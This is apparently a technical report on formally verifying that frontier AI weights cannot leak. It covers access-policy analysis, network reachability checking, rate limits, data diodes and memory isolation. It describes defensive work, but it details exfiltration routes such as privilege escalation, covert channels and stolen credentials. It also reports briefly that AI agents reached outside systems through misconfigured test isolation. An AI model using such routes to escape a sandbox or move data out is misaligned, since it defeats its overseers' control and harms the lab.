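Backes and colleagues describe a university course whose policy lets everybody read the course folder but denies students the answer sheet, so anyone on the internet who isn't a student can download the answers. In another example, a queue should accept messages from only one source. One version of the policy requires the request to name that source. The other uses a slightly different operator, which requires only that *if* the request names a source, it is the right one. A request that names no source passes, so anyone can write to the queue.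 A person reading the two policies side by side could easily miss this difference, which is plain when the policies are written as formulas.

IAM policies may contain wildcards, where `*` matches any run of characters and `?` matches exactly one. Wildcards make policy analysis PSPACE-complete, so some policies could take impractically long, though few do. Zelkova answered 99 percent of one million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. It starts three solvers at once and takes the first answer. Amazon wrote one of the three, for complicated text patterns. In a sample of a million questions that had a request that satisfied them, this solver finished first only 525 times, but often in cases where the other two would never have finished.

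In 2018, AWS services made between a few million and tens of millions of calls a day to Zelkova. By 2022, AWS was generating a billion solver queries a day, mostly because it ran checks automatically whenever a customer changed a policy and repeated them at intervals. A single policy can account for many queries, so the figure measures query volume rather than the number of policies checked.

One of the largest uses is a check for public access to S3, Amazon's file storage. If a customer has turned on Block Public Access and tries to attach a policy to a storage folder, AWS first checks whether the policy would make the folder public. This requires a definition of "public" that needs no input from the customer. According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), AWS extracts the specific trusted accounts, networks and users from the policy, and treats the policy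 as public if it grants access to anyone outside that small set. Network addresses complicate this, because one company's range can contain thousands of addresses, and a tool that counts each as a separate trusted party may wrongly classify the policy as public.

If the solver runs out of time, AWS treats the folder as public. This is the safe choice for secrecy, but it can lock out legitimate users who have changed nothing. AWS tested a newer version of one solver and found that it solved some problems that the old version could not, but timed out on others that the old version could solve, so AWS kept both.

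For model weights, "not public" is a very weak guarantee, because a folder that five thousand employees and a named contractor can read passes the check. Zelkova also analyses only AWS policies, and the research system that OpenAI described in 2024 ran on Microsoft's Azure. A lab could write its own translation of access policies into logic, as at least one company outside Amazon has done for IAM. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes how Stedi used Microsoft's solver Z3 to check that its staff could not read customers' data. A lab needs a similar proof that most of its own employees cannot read the weights.

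### Asking who has access

Someone using Zelkova has to state the property to check, and few AWS customers were going to do that. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer, which instead finds what a policy permits and lets the customer decide which of those permissions are intended.

Suppose a policy for a weight store has these three rules:

1. Allow requests from the cluster network or the office network.
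2. Allow requests from an outside auditor.
3. Deny requests from the office network unless the requester works for the lab.

A request can come from the cluster, the office or anywhere else, and the requester can belong to the lab, the auditor or any other organisation. The policy allows five of these nine combinations. Access Analyzer's method condenses them into three findings: anyone on the cluster network has access, the auditor has access, and lab employees on the office network have access. A reviewer might accept the last two but object to the first, because "anyone" includes visitors and outside programs running on the cluster.

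The findings cover every permitted request, but they can also cover forbidden ones. For example, the second finding includes requests from the auditor on the office network, which rule 3 blocks. Excluding them would require an exception, and Amazon judged that exceptions would make the findings harder to understand. The method starts with the broadest descriptions and splits them only where it has to, which avoids working through every combination in a large policy.

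Access Analyzer reports access by anyone outside a "zone of trust", typically the customer's own account or organisation. This suits a company worried about outsiders, but a lab that is also worried about its own staff would have to draw a much smaller zone around the weights or write its own stricter rule.

Analyzing one policy also does not cover every way to reach the weights. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* notes that preventing privilege escalation, in which someone uses the rights they have to obtain greater ones, often requires analyzing relationships across services. For example, an employee with no access to the weight store may be able to start a machine that has access to it.

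### Cedar, a language built for analysis

Zelkova has to cope with a language that grew to suit its users, and it returns "unknown" when it meets something it can't handle. Amazon had more freedom with Cedar, a newer open-source language for permissions inside applications. A Cedar rule that repairs the first hole in the invented policy looks like this:

```
forbid (
  principal in Group::"uncleared",
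  action in [Action::"read", Action::"copy"],
  resource in Folder::"models/frontier"
);
```

In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) chose the language's features so that its translation into formulas would be *sound* (any property the analysis proves really holds), *complete* (any counterexample is real) and *decidable* (a solver can always reach an answer in principle). These choices make the language less expressive. For example, it has no general loops. On the policies of three example applications, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

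The solver searches over the data as well as the request. In one example, Cutler and colleagues replace a rule that stops interns from creating task lists with a version that looks equivalent. The solver returns an intern, a set of group memberships and a request that the old policy allowed but the new one denies. The intern can no longer see the lists he already owns. A lab could run the same comparison whenever it changes a role. OpenAI's AccessManager has used GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles to employees, and people check the suggestions. OpenAI also enforces its expected infrastructure configuration automatically on every change, usually several times a day. A solver could check at that point that a new role allows less than the one it replaces.

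These answers are reliable only if the program that enforces the policy is correct. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon tried to make it so. The team wrote a simple model of Cedar in about 1,700 lines of Lean and proved properties such as "if any forbid rule applies, the answer is no". They then wrote the program that customers run in about 15,700 lines of Rust, an ordinary programming language. To check that the two versions agree, they used *differential testing*, which feeds millions of random policies and requests to both and reports any disagreement. They also tested properties of the Rust code directly, including code that has no Lean counterpart.

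| Technique | What it checked | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | The validator, which looks for errors in policies | 4 |
| Differential testing | Access decisions, Rust against Lean | 6 |
| Differential testing | The validator, Rust against Lean | 4 |
| Property testing | Writing a policy out and reading it back leaves it unchanged | 8 |
| Property testing | Policies that pass the validator cause no type errors | 3 |

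In one disagreement, the Rust code accepted network addresses containing octal numbers and the Lean model did not. Programs differ in how they read such numbers, so one program could block an address that another reads as a different address. Some of the errors were in the Lean model. For example, it rejected a valid form of address.

The validator matters because Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation. A forbid rule that misspells an attribute of a file therefore forbids nothing, and a permit rule elsewhere may let the request through. The validator catches such mistakes beforehand by comparing the policy with a description of the application's data. More than four-fifths of the lines of proof concern the validator, and the attempt to prove that it always finishes exposed an input that would have made it run forever. Random testing had missed that bug because such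 inputs are rare.

Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that random testing missed. The most worrying was in the Rust version of `in`, the operation that determines whether a person belongs to a group. The first line of the rule above depends on it. The proofs could not reveal the mistake because they cover the Lean model, while the Rust code is tested instead, and the tests never generated an input that triggered the bug. Amazon fixed it before releasing Cedar as open source.

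*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) makes this criticism of Cedar and replaces the hand-written program with C code that a machine generates and checks, in exchange for a narrower policy language. Amazon had considered running code generated from its Lean model, but decided that engineers would find it too hard to debug and maintain.

The translation into formulas can also contain mistakes, and a wrong translation may lead to the conclusion that nobody can read a file when somebody can. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) warns that such errors are hard to catch through testing alone, and presents a Lean framework for building Cedar analyses with proofs that they are correct. AWS has released a Cedar translator written in Lean, with a proof of its soundness.

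AWS says that Cloudflare and MongoDB use Cedar, as does its own service for controlling what AI agents may do. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, accepted Cedar as an early-stage project in October 2025. None of this is evidence that an AI lab uses Cedar to protect its weights.

### Kubernetes roles and relationship graphs

OpenAI's research cluster uses Kubernetes role-based access control. A *role* lists permitted actions on kinds of resource, and a *binding* gives the role to a person, a group or a *service account*, the identity under which a program runs. Kubernetes has no deny rules, so roles can only add permissions. The formula for whether a request is allowed is therefore a long list of alternatives joined by "or", and a program can go through the bindings to list everyone who may read a stored password or key.

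Sequences of permitted actions are harder to analyze. Kubernetes divides a cluster into sections called namespaces. As in the copying trick described above, someone who may create workloads in a namespace can normally start one that loads the secrets stored there, or that runs under a more powerful service account, without having permission to read those secrets directly. Kubernetes does stop people from writing a role with more permissions than they have, unless they hold a permission called `escalate`. An analysis has to treat creating workloads, binding roles, escalating and impersonating other users as steps that can give people new permissions. The overestimating calculation described above suits this well, because Kubernetes roles can only grant permissions, not deny them. It does not check whether the Kubernetes software enforces the roles correctly.

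Relationship-based systems, the best known of which is Google's Zanzibar, store permissions as a graph. If Ana belongs to the evaluations team, the team may view a folder, and the folder contains a weight file, then Ana may view the file. With simple rules like these, a graph search can list everyone who has access now. The list goes out of date as soon as someone adds a group of contractors to the evaluations team.

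A stronger guarantee covers every graph that the rules permit, which requires a solver that searches over relationships, as Cedar's does. Cutler and colleagues rewrote two example applications from OpenFGA, an open-source Zanzibar-style system, as Cedar policies that they could then analyse. Two examples are a small sample, but they show that a solver can analyse at least some relationship-based rules. A lab gains most from this if it adds a forbid rule for uncleared people. No later change to teams or folders can then give an uncleared person direct access, provided that the clearance records are correct and nobody can alter them improperly.

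### Stolen credentials, insiders and the wrong rule

In the formulas above, the person making the request is whoever the login system identified. If an attacker steals a cleared researcher's credentials, the attacker's requests satisfy the policy and the proof remains valid. Stolen credentials are less useful if the policy also requires requests to come from the lab's own network, and a solver can prove that this condition applies to every read of a frontier file. An attacker who controls the researcher's machine inside the network can still satisfy the policy.

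The same is true of an insider with authorized access, but a proof can at least establish how many such people there are. If the policy and the current group lists show that exactly 40 accounts can read a set of weights, the lab knows which 40 to watch and can ask whether all of them need access. Under a two-person approval rule, a dishonest account holder would also need a second person's approval to read the weights.

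Somebody also has to state the intended rule, which is where the invented policy went wrong. Its author proved that uncleared staff could not read files in the frontier folder, but the lab wanted to protect the weights wherever they were stored. The rule must also cover exceptions. OpenAI says its research sometimes requires exceptions to its security controls, with other measures to compensate. If the stated rule omits an exception, the check will fail on legitimate work and engineers will be tempted to switch it off.

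Language models may help write access policies. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses one to turn instructions and policy documents into Cedar rules, then automatically checks for syntax errors, mismatches with the application's data and rules that contradict each other. *AutoCedar* (2026) also uses a verifier while a model writes the policy. Checks like these would accept the invented policy despite its hole, because it contains no contradiction. A person would still have to notice that "may not read" was meant to include copying.

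## Can a lab prove that data cannot leave its network?

A lab can prove that no packet from its weight servers can reach an unapproved address, if its routers and firewalls behave as their configurations describe. Access rules alone can't guarantee this, because a program that has permission to read the weights can then try to send them anywhere. The proof does not cover data hidden in approved traffic, so a lab also has to limit how much traffic leaves.

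### Why probing is not enough

Every packet starts with a header that includes where it came from and where it should go. Filters usually read five of the header's fields: the protocol (8 bits), the source and destination addresses (32 bits each), and the source and destination ports (16 bits each), which identify the programs at either end. Together these fields have 104 bits, or about 2 × 10^31 possible combinations. A tester who sent a billion packets a second would need more than 600 trillion years to try them all. The newer IPv6 addresses are four times as long, so they allow far more combinations.

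In practice testers try a sample, which will expose a firewall that blocks nothing but will probably miss one that lets through a single forgotten address. Ordinary use may not reveal the mistake either. Bjørner and Jayaraman (2016), in *Checking Cloud Contracts in Microsoft Azure*, point out that operators may notice a misconfiguration only when someone attacks the network or a correctly configured device fails.

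Network verification avoids sending packets altogether. It computes from the configuration which packets could get from one place to another.

### Routers and firewalls as functions

*Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) gave the problem a simple mathematical form. It treats a packet header as a string of *L* bits and ignores what the fields mean. A pattern such as `10xx` stands for every header that starts with 10, because `x` matches either bit. Each router or firewall is modeled as a function that takes a header and the port (here, the physical socket) where it arrived, and returns the headers that come out and the ports they leave through. The function returns the empty set if the device drops the packet, and a different header if the device rewrites addresses.

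Suppose a lab's network uses 8-bit headers. The first four bits give the destination, which is inside the lab if it starts with 0 and outside if it starts with 1. The only approved outside destination is 1010, a server for software updates. The weight server sends its packets through these devices:

1. A router sends `1xxxxxxx` to the firewall and `0xxxxxxx` to the internal network.
2. The firewall passes `1010xxxx` to the internet and drops everything else.
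3. A log relay on the internal network accepts `0110xxxx`, changes the destination to 1101, which belongs to an outside monitoring company, and sends the packet out over its own link.

The tool starts with `xxxxxxxx`, all 256 headers that the weight server could send, and applies each function in turn:

| Path | After the router | At the next device | Leaves the lab as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the firewall | `1xxxxxxx` | `1010xxxx` | `1010xxxx` |
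| Through the log relay | `0xxxxxxx` | `0110xxxx` | `1101xxxx` |

The second row breaks the rule. The tool runs the functions backwards and finds that the weight server can cause the leak by sending any packet that matches `0110xxxx`. The firewall is configured correctly and would pass a test. The leak comes from a relay that somebody probably installed for an unrelated purpose.

The method saves time by handling whole patterns at once, since simulating every packet takes time proportional to 2^*L*. However, *m* patterns passing through a device with *n* rules can split into as many as *m* × *n* pieces. Kazemian and colleagues argue that patterns rarely split this much in real networks, where each pattern matches only a few rules. Under that assumption, the time grows with *dR*², where *d* is the largest number of devices a packet crosses and *R* is the largest number of rules in any one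 device.

They tried the method on Stanford University's backbone, which had 26 routers and switches, more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 filter rules. On a laptop, checking whether packets could get from one part of the network to another took 13 seconds on average. The tool also found that packets to ten addresses would circle through the network until a built-in counter expired. These loops waste capacity and don't leak data, but like the leak above, they arose from two mechanisms that each worked correctly alone.

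### Batfish and solver-based checking

Header space analysis starts from the forwarding tables that routers are using now. Routers build most of these tables themselves by exchanging messages, so an engineer planning a configuration change does not yet have the new tables to analyse. Batfish, an open-source tool described in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, computes the tables that a set of configuration files would produce and checks where packets would go. It found many misconfigurations in two large university networks, and the operators confirmed and fixed most of them. Batfish can also analyse Amazon cloud configurations together with a company's own network, which suits a lab that uses both.

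An SMT solver can check a network rule the same way it checks an access policy. The engineer uses it to search for a packet that can get from a weight server to an internet address that is not on the approved list.

| Method | Starts from | How it finds a leak | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header space analysis | Current forwarding tables and filter rules | Follows sets of headers along every path | Sets can split into too many pieces |
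| Batfish | Configuration files | Computes the resulting tables, then follows packets through them | Needs an accurate model of each vendor's devices |
| Solver-based checking | A formula for the network or for one device | Searches for a packet that breaks the rule | Can be slow when it has to list many separate paths |

Batfish is most useful to a lab before a change, and header space analysis is most useful afterwards. A solver can do either job. All three require someone to write down which destinations the weight servers may reach.

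### Tiros at Amazon

Amazon's Tiros is the deployment closest to what a lab would want. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, describes how Tiros expresses the rules of AWS networking in logic. The version for one of its solvers has more than 240 rules, covering matters such as the order in which a firewall applies its entries. Tiros combines these general rules with a snapshot of a customer's network and a question about that network.

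One version represents the network as a graph whose links exist only for certain packets. For example, the link from a machine into its local network exists only for packets that carry the machine's own address as their source. The solver MonoSAT then searches for a packet that has a path from start to finish. Another version, for the solver Soufflé, can define indirect access, so that one machine can tunnel to another if it can log in directly or through a chain of other machines. This matters for weights because an intruder can use a permitted connection to one machine to reach the next.

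On 10,000 randomly chosen customer snapshots from December 2018, MonoSAT took a median of 1.39 seconds and at most 2.6 seconds. On artificial networks, it could usually handle 100,000 machines, while Soufflé could usually handle only 10,000. But one network of 10,000 machines took MonoSAT almost an hour and Soufflé 81 seconds, because the query was for every open path and MonoSAT had to search for each one separately. A third solver, Vampire, was too slow to be useful. Amazon therefore had good reason to maintain more than one translation, although each extra one could introduce mistakes.

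The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates worked with AWS to check new network designs with Tiros before putting them into use. The checks prove that a design has no paths through which an attacker could carry data out. A lab could check whether any such path starts at its weight servers, though Backes and colleagues give no example from an AI lab.

Amazon has also built the model into products. Its Inspector service checks six reachability properties on customers' networks, and *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths* describes VPC Reachability Analyzer, which uses the Tiros model. A customer names a source and a destination, and the analyzer, which AWS still offers, shows a path between them if there is one. To prove that weights cannot leave, a lab has to check every possible exit, so checking individual pairs is enough only if the list of pairs includes every exit.

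### Microsoft and other large networks

Microsoft has used a solver-based tool called SecGuru in its Azure cloud since 2013. *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2016) explains that SecGuru can check whether a policy permits particular traffic and can list how two policies differ in effect. After simplifying an old firewall with hundreds of overlapping rules, an engineer can use this comparison to prove that the shorter version blocks the same packets.

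SecGuru does not check paths through a whole network. Microsoft works around this limit by giving each device its own *contract*. A contract might require a switch to send traffic for a certain rack to any of four switches above it. Because the data centre has a regular layout, the whole network delivers traffic correctly if every device meets its contract. *Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) reports that a second tool, RCDC, checks forwarding tables this way, in parallel and without a snapshot of the whole network. Tantsura's *The only constant in life is change* (2022) reports that by then Microsoft was continuously checking more than 100,000 devices and making thousands of changes a day.

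OpenAI ran its research cluster on Azure in 2024, so Microsoft's checks may well have covered the physical network beneath it. Those checks would not have shown whether OpenAI's own list of approved addresses was right. Many of Microsoft's contracts also concern whether traffic arrives where it should, while a lab mainly needs to ensure that some traffic never arrives.

Regular layouts also help other methods. In *Scaling Network Verification using Symmetry and Surgery*, Plotkin, Bjørner and colleagues shrink a network before checking it. They remove irrelevant parts and exploit the symmetry between backup routers, and they prove that the answer for the small network holds for the large one. This is the same idea as symmetry reduction in model checking, and it fails in the same way if supposedly identical routers are configured differently.

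Real data centres are often less regular than their designs. In *S2*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe one with more than 16,000 switches from at least five vendors, each with about 10,000 lines of configuration. Batfish had not finished analysing it after two hours, even when limited to IPv4 addresses. Their tool, S2, reuses Batfish's models but divides the work among many servers and computes routes for one group of addresses at a time. It can check networks with 10,000 routers and a billion routes within two hours. Several of its developers work at ByteDance, which also trains AI models, but they built S2 to prevent outages and do not discuss protecting model weights.

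Other companies have adopted related methods. Alibaba began using network verification in its global network in 2016 and makes about a thousand updates to that network each month, according to *The Practice of Network Verification in Alibaba Global WAN*. *Model Checking for Flexible Networking Protocols* describes how Google engineers apply a model checker to routing protocols they designed. The technique is therefore mature enough for a lab's network, and the network's size is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

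### Limiting how much can leave

Even a perfect filter has to leave some paths open. A public AI service must send answers to its users, and a training cluster has to report whether it is working. A lab can still limit how many bytes these paths carry.

A common rate limiter works like an allowance. It holds at most *b* bytes of credit, gains *r* bytes of credit per second until it is full, and spends one byte of credit for each byte it sends. When the credit runs out, packets wait. The lab wants to prove that in any window of *t* seconds,

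```
bytes sent <= b + r*t
```

The proof needs only the invariant that the credit always stays between 0 and *b*. The bytes sent during the window equal the credit at the start, plus the credit gained, minus the credit left at the end. The starting credit is at most *b*, the gain is at most *rt*, and the final credit is at least 0, so the bytes sent are at most *b* + *rt*, whatever the sender does. The limiter's clock is part of the trusted computing base, because if it jumped forward an hour, the sender would gain an hour's credit at once.

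At a limit of one megabit a second, sending one terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. A burst allowance of one gigabyte would shorten this by a little over two hours. The limit does not prevent the theft, but the lab has about three months to detect it before the full terabyte has been sent.

A rate limit works only if it applies to all outgoing traffic combined. If a thousand machines each have their own limiter set to one megabit a second, together they can send the terabyte in a little over two hours, even though every limiter satisfies its proof. A thief can also compress the weights first. If that reduces them to a quarter of their size, sending them at one megabit a second takes 23 days instead of 93.

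A busy public service needs more than a megabit a second. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, note that services which stream their answers typically wrap each token in about 200 bytes of packaging. At 10,000 tokens a second, the packaging alone takes 16 megabits a second, enough to carry out a terabyte in six days. If the protected cluster sent only the text, at about four bytes per token, and a machine outside added the packaging, a limit of 0.32 megabits a second would be enough, and carrying out a terabyte would take about 290 days. A lab that wants a low limit should design its service around that limit from the start.

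Rate limits do little to protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key takes a fraction of a millisecond to send at one megabit per second. An attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the weights only needs to get the key out of the network.

### One-way links and guards

A *data diode* is a link that carries data in only one direction. A common form is an optical fibre with only a light source at the sending end and only a detector at the receiving end. No software error can reverse the flow, so the proof depends on the hardware and on the absence of any other link.

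A diode that points into the weight cluster protects secrecy because data and software can enter through it but nothing can come back. The sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived, so it has to send extra copies or error-correcting data. Ordinary internet connections don't work over the diode because they need replies. A diode that points outward lets the cluster publish its logs or answers and prevents attackers from sending commands back through the same link, but it doesn't stop the weights from leaving.

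An outward link therefore needs a *guard*, a program that inspects each message and blocks or changes any that breaks the security policy. In *vCDS*, Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues criticise existing military systems of this kind for running on software that nobody has formally verified. They propose a system built on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs. Their design follows the Bell-LaPadula model, whose main rules are that a program may read data only at or below its own security level and may create data only at or above that level.

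The second rule would close the remaining hole in the invented access policy, which let a cleared person read frontier weights and save them in a shared folder. A program cleared for frontier weights could not write to a folder that everyone can read. But the rule would also stop the program from answering members of the public. An AI service has to make an exception for its answers, and security then depends on what the guard lets through.

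### RAND's secure inference data centre

In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed a building based on these ideas. It would run trained models and protect them from the most capable states, a level of protection that corresponds to SL5. The building would be divided into strictly separated partitions, with data diodes to control which way data flows and formally verified protocols to govern communication across the partitions. RAND wants designers to keep only the features that the purpose requires, from the overall concept down to the circuits, and to use formal methods for the components that need the highest assurance.

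A narrow protocol is easier to verify than a general-purpose network. Suppose the partition that holds the weights accepts only questions of limited length and returns one answer, also of limited length, to each. A model checker can explore every order of messages and confirm that the partition never sends anything else. If the partition used a general-purpose network instead, engineers would have to check remote logins, file transfers, software updates and much more.

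In exchange, RAND accepts severe restrictions: limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Comer and Young (2026) had reached similar trade-offs in March in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, while working out how to protect an AI data centre from a state. They started from the losses the facility must avoid, listed the steps it had to perform, and removed every step and feature they could. The resulting design tolerates delays and works intermittently. It has fixed software, no networking, very few people on site and tight control over what enters. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre can improve its security only to a limited extent.

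These restrictions make attacks harder and proofs easier. Fixed software keeps matching the model that engineers verified, and fewer connections mean fewer paths to analyse. But the restrictions also rule out most of a lab's daily work, because researchers change their code constantly and training clusters need fast networks between thousands of machines. RAND recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and does not present it as a replacement for ordinary AI data centres.

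RAND says existing technology is enough to build such a facility now, although in 2024 it judged SL5 unattainable. The most likely reason for the difference is that the new design gives up a lot of flexibility and protects only models that have finished training. The design is still a proposal, and RAND recommends detailed design work and prototypes next.

### Leaks outside the model

Reachability analysis examines packet headers and ignores packet contents. If a weight server may contact an approved server, the analysis cannot distinguish a software request from a piece of a weight file sent to that server. Even downloading requires the weight server to send a request out. Approving a destination therefore means trusting it not to store or forward what it receives.

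Permitted traffic can carry hidden data even when a guard checks its visible content. Cankaya and colleagues describe data hidden in unused parts of a packet, in packet timing and in physical properties of the light in a fibre. They propose a gateway that rewrites the free header fields, evens out the timing and records a cryptographic fingerprint of all the content that passes. An inspector could later ask the operator for the original data and rerun the computation to check whether the declared model produced it. They designed the gateway for countries to check compliance with AI agreements, but a lab could use the same parts against a thief. They have specified the device but not built it, and they leave some hiding places, such as diagnostic readings that nobody can recompute, to other rules.

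How much a hidden channel matters depends on what the thief wants. At 100 bits a second, it would need about 2,500 years to carry a terabyte, but less than three seconds to carry a 256-bit key. Noninterference would rule out such channels, but no service that answers questions about its data can fully satisfy it, so a lab has to settle for limiting how much leaks.

Data can leave a lab without crossing its network. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte, and a reachability model does not cover someone carrying a drive out of the building. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) makes a similar point about devices that monitor traffic, which work only if almost all communication passes through them. The limits on staff and materials in Comer and Young's plan address this problem, and better network analysis cannot replace them.

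The model may also differ from the real network. Vendors interpret the same command differently. One routing command removes all private network numbers from a route on some vendors' switches, but only those before the first public number on others. Wang and colleagues cite a large provider that traced 30 percent of its incidents to such differences. Microsoft compares its simulator's routes with those of its production switches every day. It also runs device software in an emulator, which reproduces the software's bugs but takes about an hour for a hundred routers, while the simulator handles 10,000 in minutes.

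A snapshot also goes out of date as soon as someone changes a rule, and it omits any cable or relay that nobody recorded. In 2026, AI labs reported that agents had reached outside systems during tests with misconfigured isolation. A reachability check on the live configuration before each test could catch such mistakes, but only if the lab has specified what the test may reach and the check includes every connection.

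## Can it be proved that one workload cannot reach another's memory?

Two programs on one computer can leak data to each other without using the network, because they share memory chips. Operating-system researchers and a cloud provider, not AI labs, have proved that a few small kernels and hypervisor components isolate such programs from each other on ordinary processors. Those proofs don't cover the Linux kernel that containers share, or the memory inside an accelerator, which holds a model's weights while it runs.

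### Two translations for every address

Programs refer to memory by *virtual addresses*. The operating system keeps a table that maps each virtual address to physical memory. A hypervisor adds a second table, which the virtual machine cannot change. The first table then gives only a *guest physical address*, and the processor uses the second to translate this into a real address, a step called *second-stage translation*. Both tables map memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes.

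Suppose one server runs two virtual machines. One holds weights, and the other is a sandbox for code that an AI model has written.

| Virtual machine | Guest page | Real page |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0 | 812 |
| Weights | 1 | 340 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 97 |
| Sandbox | 1 | 511 |

Both machines have a page 0, but they map to different real pages. Someone who takes over the sandbox can rewrite its first table, but every address still passes through the second table, where no sandbox entry leads to real page 812 or 340. If an address has no entry, the processor stops the access and hands control to the hypervisor.

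This is hard to get right because the tables change as the hypervisor moves pages around when machines start and stop, and the processor keeps copies of recent translations to save time. *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows why the order of operations matters. To give a page to a new owner, the hypervisor should remove the old owner's entry, erase the copies of it, and then add the new entry. If it erases the copies first, another processor core can reload the old entry before the hypervisor removes it. Both owners can then reach the page, although the tables look correct.

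Li and colleagues also describe an attack that works even when the tables and the copies are both correct. The hypervisor fills a page with zeros before giving it to a new owner, but the zeros may be only in the processor's data cache while main memory still holds the old contents. The new owner can then turn off caching for that page in its own first table and read the old contents directly from main memory. To prevent this, the hypervisor must write the zeros from the cache to main memory before it hands over the page.

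### Two runs that must look the same

An obvious invariant to prove is that every page in a machine's second-stage table belongs to that machine. It isn't enough. Let A be the sandbox and B the machine with the weights, and suppose the hypervisor forgets to clear pages:

| Event | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B writes a number to real page 340 | 7 | 3 |
| B shuts down, and the hypervisor gives page 340 to A | – | – |
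| A reads page 340 | 7 | 3 |

A owns the page when it reads it, so the invariant holds throughout, yet A has learned B's number.

*Noninterference* rules this out. It requires that if A's own inputs are the same in two runs, A's observations are also the same, whatever B does. In the table, A does the same thing twice and sees different numbers, so the property fails. It can also fail when no page moves between the machines. If both machines draw on one pool of free memory, A can request pages until the hypervisor refuses, and so find out how much B is using. A program inside B could then vary B's memory use to send A a message, one bit at a time.

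Nobody can compare every pair of runs, so the proof works step by step. It needs two conditions:

1. A step by B leaves everything A can observe unchanged.
2. If two states look the same to A, and the same step by A occurs in each, the resulting states also look the same to A.

The hypervisor's own steps, such as clearing a page and passing it on, must be treated similarly. By induction, A's observations then match however long the runs last. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* gives a small example of a violation. Two machines each have a public and a private register, and their public registers match, so an observer who sees only those cannot tell the machines apart. A program then sets the public register to 1 or leaves it alone, depending on the private register's value. Afterward the public registers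 differ, and the observer can infer something about the private values.

Practical versions of noninterference exempt explicitly permitted information flows and cover only the observations included in the model. Most models omit how long operations take, so they don't cover timing leaks.

### Carrying the property down to the code

Proving all this directly about thousands of lines of C would be very laborious. Verifiers usually prove it for a short abstract specification and then show that the code *refines* the specification. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, define refinement in a way that amounts to this:

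```
for every starting state s and every sequence of steps a:
    outcomes(code, s, a)  is a subset of  outcomes(specification, s, a)
```

If the code produces only outcomes that the specification permits, any invariant that rules out bad outcomes in the specification also holds for the code.

Noninterference needs more care because it compares two outcomes. Suppose the specification lets a call return either 0 or 1 to A, leaving the choice to the programmer. Code that returns one bit of B's encryption key is a valid refinement, since the result is always 0 or 1, but it leaks that bit to A.

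A stricter definition solves this problem. If two states look the same to A, every outcome permitted from the first must look the same to A as every outcome permitted from the second. The specification with the open choice fails this test, because one run may return 0 and the other 1. If a specification passes, so does the code that refines it, because the code's outcomes are a subset of those already compared. Murray and colleagues use a formulation that refinement preserves, and they estimate that working on the specification instead of the C code cut the effort by about a factor of ten.

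### seL4

The system they verified, seL4, is a *microkernel*, an operating-system core that provides little more than memory management, scheduling and messages. Programs run on top of it in separate partitions, and one partition can hold an entire copy of Linux. The proofs came in stages:

- *Functional correctness* (2009): the C code does only what the specification allows. This took about 25 person-years.
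- *Integrity* (2011): a program can change only what its *capabilities* permit. A capability is a token, kept by the kernel, that combines a reference to an object with rights over it, and programs cannot forge one.
- *Information flow*: a partition learns about another only through channels that the configuration permits.

The last proof covers 8,830 lines of C. It assumes that the attacker knows all the code and the configuration, and that every program running after setup is malicious and colluding with the others.

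Murray and colleagues found no information leak that required a change to the existing kernel code, but they found features that partitions must not share. For example, one kind of message makes the sender wait until the receiver is ready, so the receiver can pass information back by choosing when to accept. They also had to add a scheduler that gives each partition fixed slices of time, because otherwise the time one partition receives would depend on how busy the others are.

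The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says the proofs assume that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state. They also assume that the kernel correctly manages the processor's caches and its stored copies of address translations. Both flaws that Li and colleagues describe would occur in this part of the kernel's work. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* explains that, on two processor families, a further proof shows that the machine code matches the C, so the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct.

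The information-flow theorem that Murray and colleagues proved has two more restrictions that matter for AI servers. It covers only a single processor, and it excludes *direct memory access* (DMA), by which a device such as a network card or GPU reads and writes memory without going through the processor. Many computers have an *IOMMU*, which applies a translation table to devices as second-stage translation does to virtual machines, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists no configuration that includes one.

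The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional defect in verified code since 2009. It also reports defects in multicore and x64 virtualisation configurations, which have no proof, and small defects in every kind of code that the proofs assume is correct. This is the developers' own account, but they are candid about failures. For example, the release notes for *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* describe a defect in verified Arm configurations that, with the right timing, let one operating-system-level thread overwrite a processor register belonging to another. This is interference between workloads. The theorem was still valid because it assumes that the code that saves and restores registers when the kernel switches threads is correct.

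The seL4 Foundation has since announced a completed confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, which makes seL4 more useful on current hardware. seL4 still suits a small, fixed system, such as the guard on an outgoing link, much better than a server full of accelerators.

### The Nitro Isolation Engine

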